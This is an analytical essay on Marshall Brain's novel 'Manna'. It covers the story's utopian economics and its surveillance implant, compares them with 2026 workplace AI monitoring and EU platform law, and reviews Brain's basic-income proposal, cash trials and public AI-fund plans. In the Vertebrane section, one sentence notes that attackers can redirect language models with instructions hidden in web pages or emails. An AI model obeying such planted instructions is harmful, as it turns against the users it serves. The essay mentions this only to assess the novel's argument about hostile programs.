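After a year in terrafoam, Jacob finds two women, Linda and Cynthia, sitting on his roommate's bunk with a 3,000-page catalog. They come from the Australia Project. An American programmer called Eric Renson founded a corporation, sold a billion people one share each for $1,000, and used the trillion dollars to buy land, mines and factories. Australia later merged with the project. Robots do all the work, and every shareholder receives 1,000 credits a week to spend on what the robots make. Housing costs 100 to 500 credits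 a week, and the outfit Cynthia is wearing cost 6. Nobody earns credits or can have more than anyone else. The credits are a way to divide up what is scarce, such as the power available on a given day.

Both countries have capable robots. In America a few people own the robots and the land, so everyone else depends on those owners. In Australia the shareholders own the robots equally.

The land purchase is the most believable of the project's figures. Renson pays $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles, or 960 million acres. That is about $260 an acre, a high price for the outback. The buyers of the Kidman cattle business paid roughly 20 Australian dollars an acre in 2016, cattle included.

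The rest is much harder to believe. Renson makes a billion people self-sufficient for about $600 billion, or $600 each. If that figure includes the land, only $350 each remains for factories, mines and everything else. By comparison, American buildings and equipment were worth roughly $100,000 a person when Brain wrote. Solar panels on about 3 percent of Australia would supply a billion people with as much energy per person as Americans use, but at today's prices the panels alone would cost around $4,000 a person.

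The plan works only if robots build more robots, and then the panels and houses, almost for free. Getting from $600 or $350 to $100,000 takes seven or eight doublings, so a stock of machines that doubled every year would get there within a decade. Brain's claim that "everything can be free" rests entirely on this kind of growth, which he assumes without showing how a robot factory could copy itself that quickly.

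Jacob can leave because his father, who was well off enough to raise his children in a four-bedroom house with a pool, bought two shares in his name years earlier. Jacob gives the spare share to his roommate, Burt, although Jacob says all of his own relatives are in terrafoam too. Everyone without a share stays behind. The project gives its members equal ownership, but much of the world could not afford to join. Burt likes to lecture Jacob about the billions who lived on a dollar or two a day while Jacob's family enjoyed its pool, and a share would have cost those people 500 to 1,000 days' income.

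Chapter 6, which is included in the older copy of "Manna", covers Jacob's arrival. He flies in on a windowless plane with about a thousand others, moves into a hotel suite and begins six weeks of orientation. Speakers ask the newcomers what they have always wanted to do. Brain compares the country to a luxury cruise that lasts a lifetime, and expects creative people to invent and compose without pay because they enjoy it. About 400,000 people arrive every day. At that rate, it would take nearly seven years to bring in a billion people, and some 17 million would be in orientation at any time. No one is punished for mistakes, but anyone who fails to fit in goes through re-orientation.

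### Vertebrane and the referees

When he joins, Jacob signs nine principles, including "Nothing is anonymous" and "Obey the rules". If he walks to a park, the system logs his path, and anyone may look it up. The system also logs who looks, so Jacob can find out who has been checking on him. In the story's America, residents are also watched but have no right to find out who is checking on them.

Vertebrane, an implant that Brain introduces in chapter 7, takes the surveillance much further. Robot surgeons replace three vertebrae in the neck with a computer and route every nerve signal to and from the brain through it. Users make calls, order goods and watch films by thinking. The computer can also exercise the body for an hour while the user's attention is on reading or chatting.

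Vertebrane records everything its users sense and do. Robot referees watch the feed live for violations, such as screaming obscenities in public. They also step in before an attack happens. If someone runs at another person with a raised bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from the muscles and takes over the body. The attacker then goes through detention and retraining.

Linda assures Jacob that "you are always in control of Vertebrane", which is false by her own description, because the referees can overrule the user. She can fairly claim that, unlike Manna, the system doesn't tell people how to spend the day, and that the citizens who live under the rules also make them. Voting is a real safeguard, but a person who loses the vote still has a computer between their brain and muscles. Jacob never meets anyone who has refused the implant or had it removed.

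He does worry that somebody could take over the system and create "an army of zombies". In chapter 8, Linda replies that Vertebrane can't run a hostile program because, much like a person, it learns, weighs what it learns and follows a strict moral code. Language models have since weakened that argument. They learn too, and attackers can still redirect them with instructions hidden in a web page or an email. Linda's answer also covers only attacks by outsiders, not misuse by the referees, who have legitimate access to every body in the country.

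Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who campaigns for a basic income (a regular payment to every citizen without a means test), raised this objection in a mostly friendly review, *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”* (Widerquist, 2014). He noted that the characters give "a centralized, impersonal computer system" great power over their bodies, and that some readers will fear its misuse even though Brain ignores the danger. He thought the American half of the book mattered most to the basic income movement, as a warning of what happens when a country holds down wages and then warehouses its workers.

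In *Manna*, a review on his own website, Barker called the opening third of the book "very, very good" and the rest bad science fiction that disregards human nature. Nikola Danaylov, introducing an interview with the book's author in *Marshall Brain* (2015), praised the book as ahead of its time in showing that societies would have to confront technological unemployment.

Readers argued over the story's economics in *Manna*, thesuperbigfrog's 2024 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One objected that the utopia needs effectively infinite resources. Another replied that the project recycles and treats resources as finite, which is closer to the text, since the credits exist to ration them. The second reader also defended the politics, pointing out that people simply buy land together and share what it yields.

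A third reader wondered whether Jacob's body might be back in the warehouse doing drudge work while he experiences a simulated paradise. Vertebrane could do this, since it already moves bodies while their owners' attention is elsewhere, and Jacob would have no way to tell.

About half of the population, including Burt, lives almost entirely in virtual worlds. Researchers are working on racks that would keep only a person's brain, in 2.5 liters of space. Jacob finds the racks creepy. He moves to a village modeled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows his own food and goes for days without using Vertebrane. Brain defends his utopia by arguing that both men get the life they chose, while everyone in terrafoam gets the same room.

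### Headsets and scores in 2026

Burger King has come closest to copying the headset. In February, Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain was testing an assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants. It tells the manager when the Diet Coke is running low or a customer reports a messy bathroom by scanning a code, much like Manna's help buttons. Employees can ask it how to make a menu item. Inc.'s *Burger King’s new AI assistant is designed to be helpful* adds that Patty can suggest replacements for a shift, as Manna 2.0 does. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company planned to have it in 7,000 North American restaurants by the end of the year.

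Patty also listens for "welcome", "please" and "thank you". Burger King told Durbin that this was "not about scoring individuals", and The Jerusalem Post describes a friendliness assessment for each restaurant rather than each employee.

The main difference is that Patty reports to a manager, while Manna replaced the managers. In July, Burger King even announced a new restaurant manager role across its American restaurants, according to QSR Web's *Burger King introduces new manager role, Whopper guarantee policy* (2026). McDonald's is automating other parts of the job. According to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026), the company's ArchIQ system, which will start to reach American restaurants in 2027, takes drive-through orders and tracks stock. It also weighs bags before they leave the window, whereas Manna had employees check them.

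Pizza delivery is closer to versions 3.0 and 4.0. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an app, Drivosity, that scores many Domino's drivers from 1 to 100 on each trip. Drivers who score below 85 get a reprimand. Too many low scores can lock drivers out of the app, which effectively fires them because the job requires it. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move* (Waite, 2026) reports that one app times how quickly workers walk to and from their cars. In Brain's story, Manna also times how quickly store staff walk.

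Waite wrote for the news site Capital & Main, and Wilkins drew on the same investigation, so their findings are not independent. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026), a trade-press summary of the investigation, says that the scores can affect scheduling and discipline as well as job security. Workers complained that the software overlooks real-world circumstances.

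Warehouses began timing tasks earlier. Amazon dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in the 13 months to September 2018 for working too slowly. Its system generated the warnings and dismissals automatically, though the company said supervisors could override them. France's data-protection regulator found that Amazon's scanners flagged any item that a worker shelved within 1.25 seconds of the last one, and any idle period of ten minutes or more. A former scanner user in thesuperbigfrog's discussion thought the device felt "a bit like" Manna, except that workers had to memorize the building's layout.

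Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, rate or dismiss workers, is now common. For the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies in six countries. Of the American companies, 90 percent used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. More than a quarter of the managers worried that nobody was clearly accountable when the software made a bad decision. The survey's definition includes plain scheduling programs, so a company counted in these figures may have nothing like Manna.

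### The missing blacklist, and the law on dismissal

No national exchange of performance scores like the one in "Manna" has appeared. The lockouts Wilkins describes shut drivers out of Domino's, not every restaurant in the country. Without the exchange, a fired worker can start again at another company, so the software lacks most of the power it has in Brain's story.

Employers have built smaller blacklists than the one in "Manna" with much simpler technology, so the obstacle is not technical. American retailers used a database called Esteem to share reports of employees who had admitted to theft and to check applicants. In 2009 Britain's privacy regulator seized files on 3,213 construction workers that more than 40 building companies had consulted before hiring. American employers must get an applicant's permission before using a report from such a database, and must provide a copy before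 rejecting the applicant because of it. Applicants can also dispute errors, which nobody in "Manna" can do.

European law now forbids version 3.0 for people who work through digital platforms, such as ride or delivery apps. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, only a human may suspend or close such a worker's account or end their contract. The platform must give its reasons in writing and answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. The guard who silently hands over the papers at Burger-G would not satisfy the rule, because he doesn't make the decision.

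A manager who approves whatever the software recommends is a harder case. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. The directive also leaves out ordinary employers, such as a hamburger restaurant with its own staff. These employers come under the EU's general data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects but allows exceptions.

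The directive also lets platform workers take their ratings with them when they leave, so a driver can show good scores to the next company or keep bad ones private. In Brain's story, companies trade the same kind of records among themselves, and workers have no say in it.

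## The proposal to pay every citizen $25,000 a year

In *Robotic Freedom*, Brain argued that every U.S. citizen should receive $25,000 a year whether or not they work. Companies would stay in private hands, and people could earn as much as they liked in addition to the payment. The proposal was milder than his fictional Australia Project, where everyone gets equal credits and nobody can earn more.

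Brain's case starts with how money moves through a company, from customers to employees, executives and shareholders. If Wal-Mart replaced a million of its 1.3 million employees with robots, their wages would go to executives and shareholders instead, a shift he called the concentration of wealth. The dismissed employees would have little to spend. One company that did this would lose few sales, because most of its customers work elsewhere, but if every large employer did it, they would all run short of customers. Brain proposed giving people money so they could keep buying.

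Total sales would fall only if much of the money going to shareholders sat idle, an assumption that Brain did not defend. Shareholders also spend money or invest it in buildings and machines, and both create sales. The assumption is plausible, since rich households save a larger share of their income, but it does not follow from automation alone.

Brain cited census figures as evidence that the shift had begun. According to those figures, the richest fifth of households received about 40 percent of all income in the 1960s and 49.4 percent by about 2000. He expected their share to reach 60 percent and then 70, but it has since risen only to about 52 percent.

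Brain also considered other remedies. He argued that banning robots would bring stagnation and leave people scrubbing toilets for another thousand years. He favored a higher minimum wage but thought it was politically unlikely and would not help people who had lost their jobs. He liked the idea of a 30-hour week, though in 2003 he objected that many poor people needed to work 60 hours a week in two or three jobs to get by. He recommended the shorter week in his 2008 talk. He thought that Congress was unlikely to expand welfare, that nobody wanted to live on it, and that government make-work would be meaningless.

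The last option was a tax on robot labor. Brain rejected it because the country had never taxed other kinds of automation. He described a burglar alarm as a robot that replaces a security guard and asked whether the government should tax alarms. Yet later in the essay he included a "robotic income tax" among his own funding ideas, explaining that the new taxes would go straight to citizens instead of to the government. That addresses his complaint about welfare systems, but tax officials would still have to decide which machines, such as burglar alarms, count as robots.

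### The central account

A central account would collect public revenue and divide it equally among citizens every month. Brain listed sixteen possible sources of revenue to start a discussion, though he did not agree with all of them.

| Kind of source | Brain's examples | His estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Public advertising | Ads on banknotes, highway bridges, road surfaces and the Washington Monument; naming rights | $100 billion a year, about $350 a person |
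| Natural resources | Oil, gas, timber, metals, water; auctions of radio frequencies | $1,500 a person in Alaska in 2002; $35 billion from one British auction |
| Fines and fees | Corporate fines, punitive damages, a national lottery, copyright licenses, toll lanes, postage on email | $100 billion a year from email |
| Taxes | Very high incomes, large estates, monopoly profits, luxuries, alcohol and tobacco, sales, property, robots | No total |
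| National mutual fund | Shares in every corporation, for example 20 percent | No total |

The advertising estimate begins with seven billion $1 bills. If each bill passes through 100 hands over its eighteen-month life, people see the backs of the bills nearly 500 billion times a year. Brain thought advertising on banknotes could earn $5 to $10 billion, or about $25 a person. He gave no calculation for the $100 billion from advertising on all public property. American companies spent roughly $245 billion on all advertising in 2003, so public property would have had to receive about two-fifths of that spending.

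Some of his other examples were one-time events. The tobacco settlement of about $300 billion comes to $1,000 a person, but the companies agreed to pay it over decades. Brain also valued a $613 million fine against Microsoft at about $200 a person, but the correct figure is about $2. The European Commission had imposed that fine, so Americans would not have received the money. Bill Gates had proposed email postage to deter spam, and it would raise less money the better it worked.

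The national mutual fund suits a robotic economy best because its dividends would grow if robots shifted income from wages to profits. Brain suggested that every corporation could give the fund a fixed percentage of its shares, or that a company that kept profits instead of paying them out could owe the fund a matching amount of stock. The second method would penalize companies for reinvesting, although Brain named investment in new ideas as one of his goals.

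In 2003 such a fund would have paid each person far less than $25,000. American corporations earned roughly $800 billion after tax. A fifth of that, with nothing kept back for investment, comes to a little over $500 a person, and the whole amount comes to about $2,700.

### What the stipend would have cost

Paying the stipend to 300 million people would have cost $7.5 trillion a year, three quarters of the $10 trillion GDP that Brain used in his FAQ. A family of four would have received $100,000, more than twice the median household income of about $43,000. Hughes (2003), in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, described the payment as going only to adults, which would have cut the cost to about $5.6 trillion. But in his own calculations, Brain divided the money among "every man, woman and child".

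Brain estimated that public advertising and email postage would together raise $200 billion a year, or less than $700 a person. To show that the rest was within reach, he pointed out that the federal government already collected more than $2 trillion, about $7,000 a person or $20,000 a household. The household figure should be compared with $65,000, because the $25,000 stipend would go to each person and the average household had 2.6 people. Even if the government had put all its revenue into the central account, leaving nothing for the army, the courts or anything else, it would have covered little more than a quarter of the cost.

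Brain replied that the payment would start small and grow over one to two decades. He suggested $500 in 2004 and $1,000 in 2005. If it kept rising by $500 a year, it would reach $25,000 in 2053. Reaching $25,000 by 2023 would have required raising the payment by $1,250 a year, and annual revenue would have had to grow by $375 billion every year for twenty years.

Brain expected economic growth to supply much of the money. When people spend $300 billion, the businesses they buy from pay staff and suppliers, who spend part of the money again, so GDP rises by more than $300 billion. Economists call this the multiplier. He thought GDP would soon reach $20 trillion.

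The effect is much weaker when the money comes from taxes. Suppose that recipients spend 90 cents of each dollar, and that the taxpayers who fund the payment would have spent 60 cents. A $300 billion payment then adds $270 billion of spending and removes $180 billion, leaving only $90 billion to multiply. If the taxpayers would have spent as much as the recipients, there is no added spending to multiply. Borrowing avoids the problem for a while, but no government can borrow three quarters of GDP every year.

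Extra spending also raises output only where workers or machines are idle. The economy Brain predicted would have plenty of idle workers and machines, so a stipend would raise growth more there than it could have in 2004.

GDP passed $20 trillion in 2018 without a stipend, though much of the increase was inflation. Real growth has still made the proposal more affordable. The stipend would be about $45,000 at today's prices, roughly half of GDP per person. In *The Second Intelligent Species*, Brain called the payment a basic income and still proposed $25,000 "in today's dollars", although by 2015 it would have taken about $32,000 to match the original sum.

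### The objections and his replies

Readers told Brain that the payments would cause inflation. He answered that the government already spent $2 trillion a year and paid Social Security to tens of millions of people while inflation stayed low. This is a reasonable answer if taxes pay for the stipend, because moving money from one person to another does not create any. Prices could still rise if people left their jobs before robots could do the work, because the economy would produce less while demand stayed high. City land would probably become more expensive in any case, since robots cannot make more of it.

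Elon Musk now makes a similar argument. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he wants the federal government to send out "universal HIGH INCOME" checks and argues that robots will bring enough growth to prevent inflation. Like Brain's reply, his argument holds only if the robots arrive before the payments begin.

When readers called the plan socialism, Brain replied that he was a capitalist who had started three businesses, and that his proposal had "nothing to do with government or collective ownership". That is true of a stipend paid from taxes, but a mutual fund that holds a fifth of every corporation for all citizens is collective ownership of that fifth, even if private investors own the rest.

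Another common question was whether the stipend would create a "nation of alcoholics". Brain listed people who already lived without wages: his wife, a former engineer who was raising their children; her retired parents; students on scholarships; and veterans who had gone to college on the GI Bill. None of those he knew had become alcoholics. But his wife and her parents had also stopped doing paid work, which is what worried many of his critics. Brain replied that such people support the economy by spending, though that is enough only if robots or other people make the things they buy.

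Brain also expected people to use their free time to invent things, start businesses and write books. His example was J. K. Rowling, who wrote the first Harry Potter book while on public assistance. He thought millions of others might do something similar if they did not have to scrub toilets for a living.

Brain's stronger argument was about people who keep working. Someone who must find a job or starve will accept almost any terms, and when millions are looking, employers can play them off against one another. He called this economic coercion. A worker with $25,000 a year could refuse bad terms. A full-time job at the 2003 minimum wage paid about $10,700, and few people who already had $25,000 would have cleaned restrooms for that. Far fewer workers would have feared dismissal, the threat that makes Manna so powerful.

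Employers would then have to pay more or automate sooner. Hughes welcomed this. The blog post *Robots* (2004) quotes his prediction that a basic income, a shorter work week and higher minimum wages would make automation "increasingly attractive", so that employment would shrink while wealth grew.

### What people did when they received cash

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Because nearly everyone receives it, researchers cannot compare Alaskans who get the money with Alaskans who don't. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu instead compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had matched its employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while spending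 of the dividend created jobs for others.

Alaska's experience contradicts Brain's claim that payments from a central account would not be "subject to the whims of politics". In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and politicians have fought over it since. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, tested a larger payment. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. It assigned people to the two groups at random. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the first group worked one to two hours a week less than the second, and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, depending on the version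 of the analysis, or 12 to 17 cents lower for each dollar they received. Recipients spent the largest part of the extra time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, which counts against Brain's hope that a stipend would help people retrain for better jobs.

A German trial published in April 2025 found no drop in work. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people 1,200 euros a month for three years, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with 1,580 people who did not get the payment. All lived alone, were 21 to 40 years old and had low to middle incomes. The recipients went on working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group. They changed jobs more often and were happier with their work, as one would expect from Brain's argument about coercion. With only 122 recipients, the trial could have missed a reduction of about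 an hour a week.

People whose payments end after three years have a good reason to keep their jobs. A permanent stipend of $45,000, nearly four times what the American trial paid, would remove that reason. Neither trial involved taxing people to raise the money, and neither was large enough to change wages or rents across a city. Alaska's dividend has no end date but is far too small to live on.

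All three studies also measured whether people quit when they could have worked. In the economy Brain predicted, many people could not find work anyway, so society would lose little if people worked fewer hours. The important question in that economy is how people live for decades without a job. Brain's retired parents-in-law are better evidence on that than any of the studies, although they had careers first.

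### Public shares in AI companies

Brain wrote that "a number of different people" had proposed a national mutual fund. Hughes traced the idea of a guaranteed income in an automated economy to a 1964 letter to President Johnson from 34 left-wing intellectuals. He also quoted Moravec, who wanted taxes on robot industries to pay everyone a pension from birth. Similar proposals have multiplied as AI companies have become more valuable.

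Altman's proposal comes closest to Brain's mutual fund. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes Altman's plan to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares to a public fund. At that rate, the fund would own Brain's 20 percent of each company after about nine years. Altman first made the proposal in 2021, when he estimated that, combined with a similar tax on land, it could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. Axios reports that he now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment.

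In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that could distribute its returns to citizens, but left open how to finance it. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory".

Senator Bernie Sanders would take a much larger share than Brain, but only from AI companies. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest ones, payable in stock. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from his office, a 5 percent dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is 5 percent of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, divided among about 340 million people. To pay Brain's stipend at today's prices with the same 5 percent dividend, the fund would have to be worth more than $300 trillion.

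The bill would also let a seven-member commission vote the public's shares and block company decisions, a power Brain never proposed. Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans surveyed that June thought the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public fund.

President Trump has considered public ownership too. In *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) reported that Trump planned to talk with AI companies about giving Americans equity, but that no legal mechanism for it existed. In July, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described reported talks about a much smaller share of 5 percent, which would be worth about $125 for each American at a valuation of $850 billion. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI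 and its rival Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

Anthropic's proposals depend on how many jobs disappear. Even with unemployment at about 5 percent, Anthropic (2026) would expand investment accounts toward covering all working-age adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. If demand for labor fell permanently, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* a basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, the profits from selling investments.

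Economists have also returned to the more conventional funding sources on Brain's list, which include two consumption taxes, a value-added tax and a national sales tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood conclude that taxes on consumption could become a main source of revenue if AI displaces human labor. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund.

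By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the American plans for a public AI fund or dividend. The closest program in American law is Trump Accounts, a savings program for children that Congress created in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, and SpaceX and Musk have promised two SpaceX shares for every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). The money goes into funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to *Trump Accounts update* (Marsden, 2026).

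Children with these accounts therefore own a small part of hundreds of companies, as every citizen would under Brain's mutual fund. But the law does not require companies to hand over shares, most Americans are too old to receive the $1,000, and the accounts do not pay a yearly income. If the investments grow by 7 percent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday, which is less than Brain's stipend would pay in one month at today's prices.
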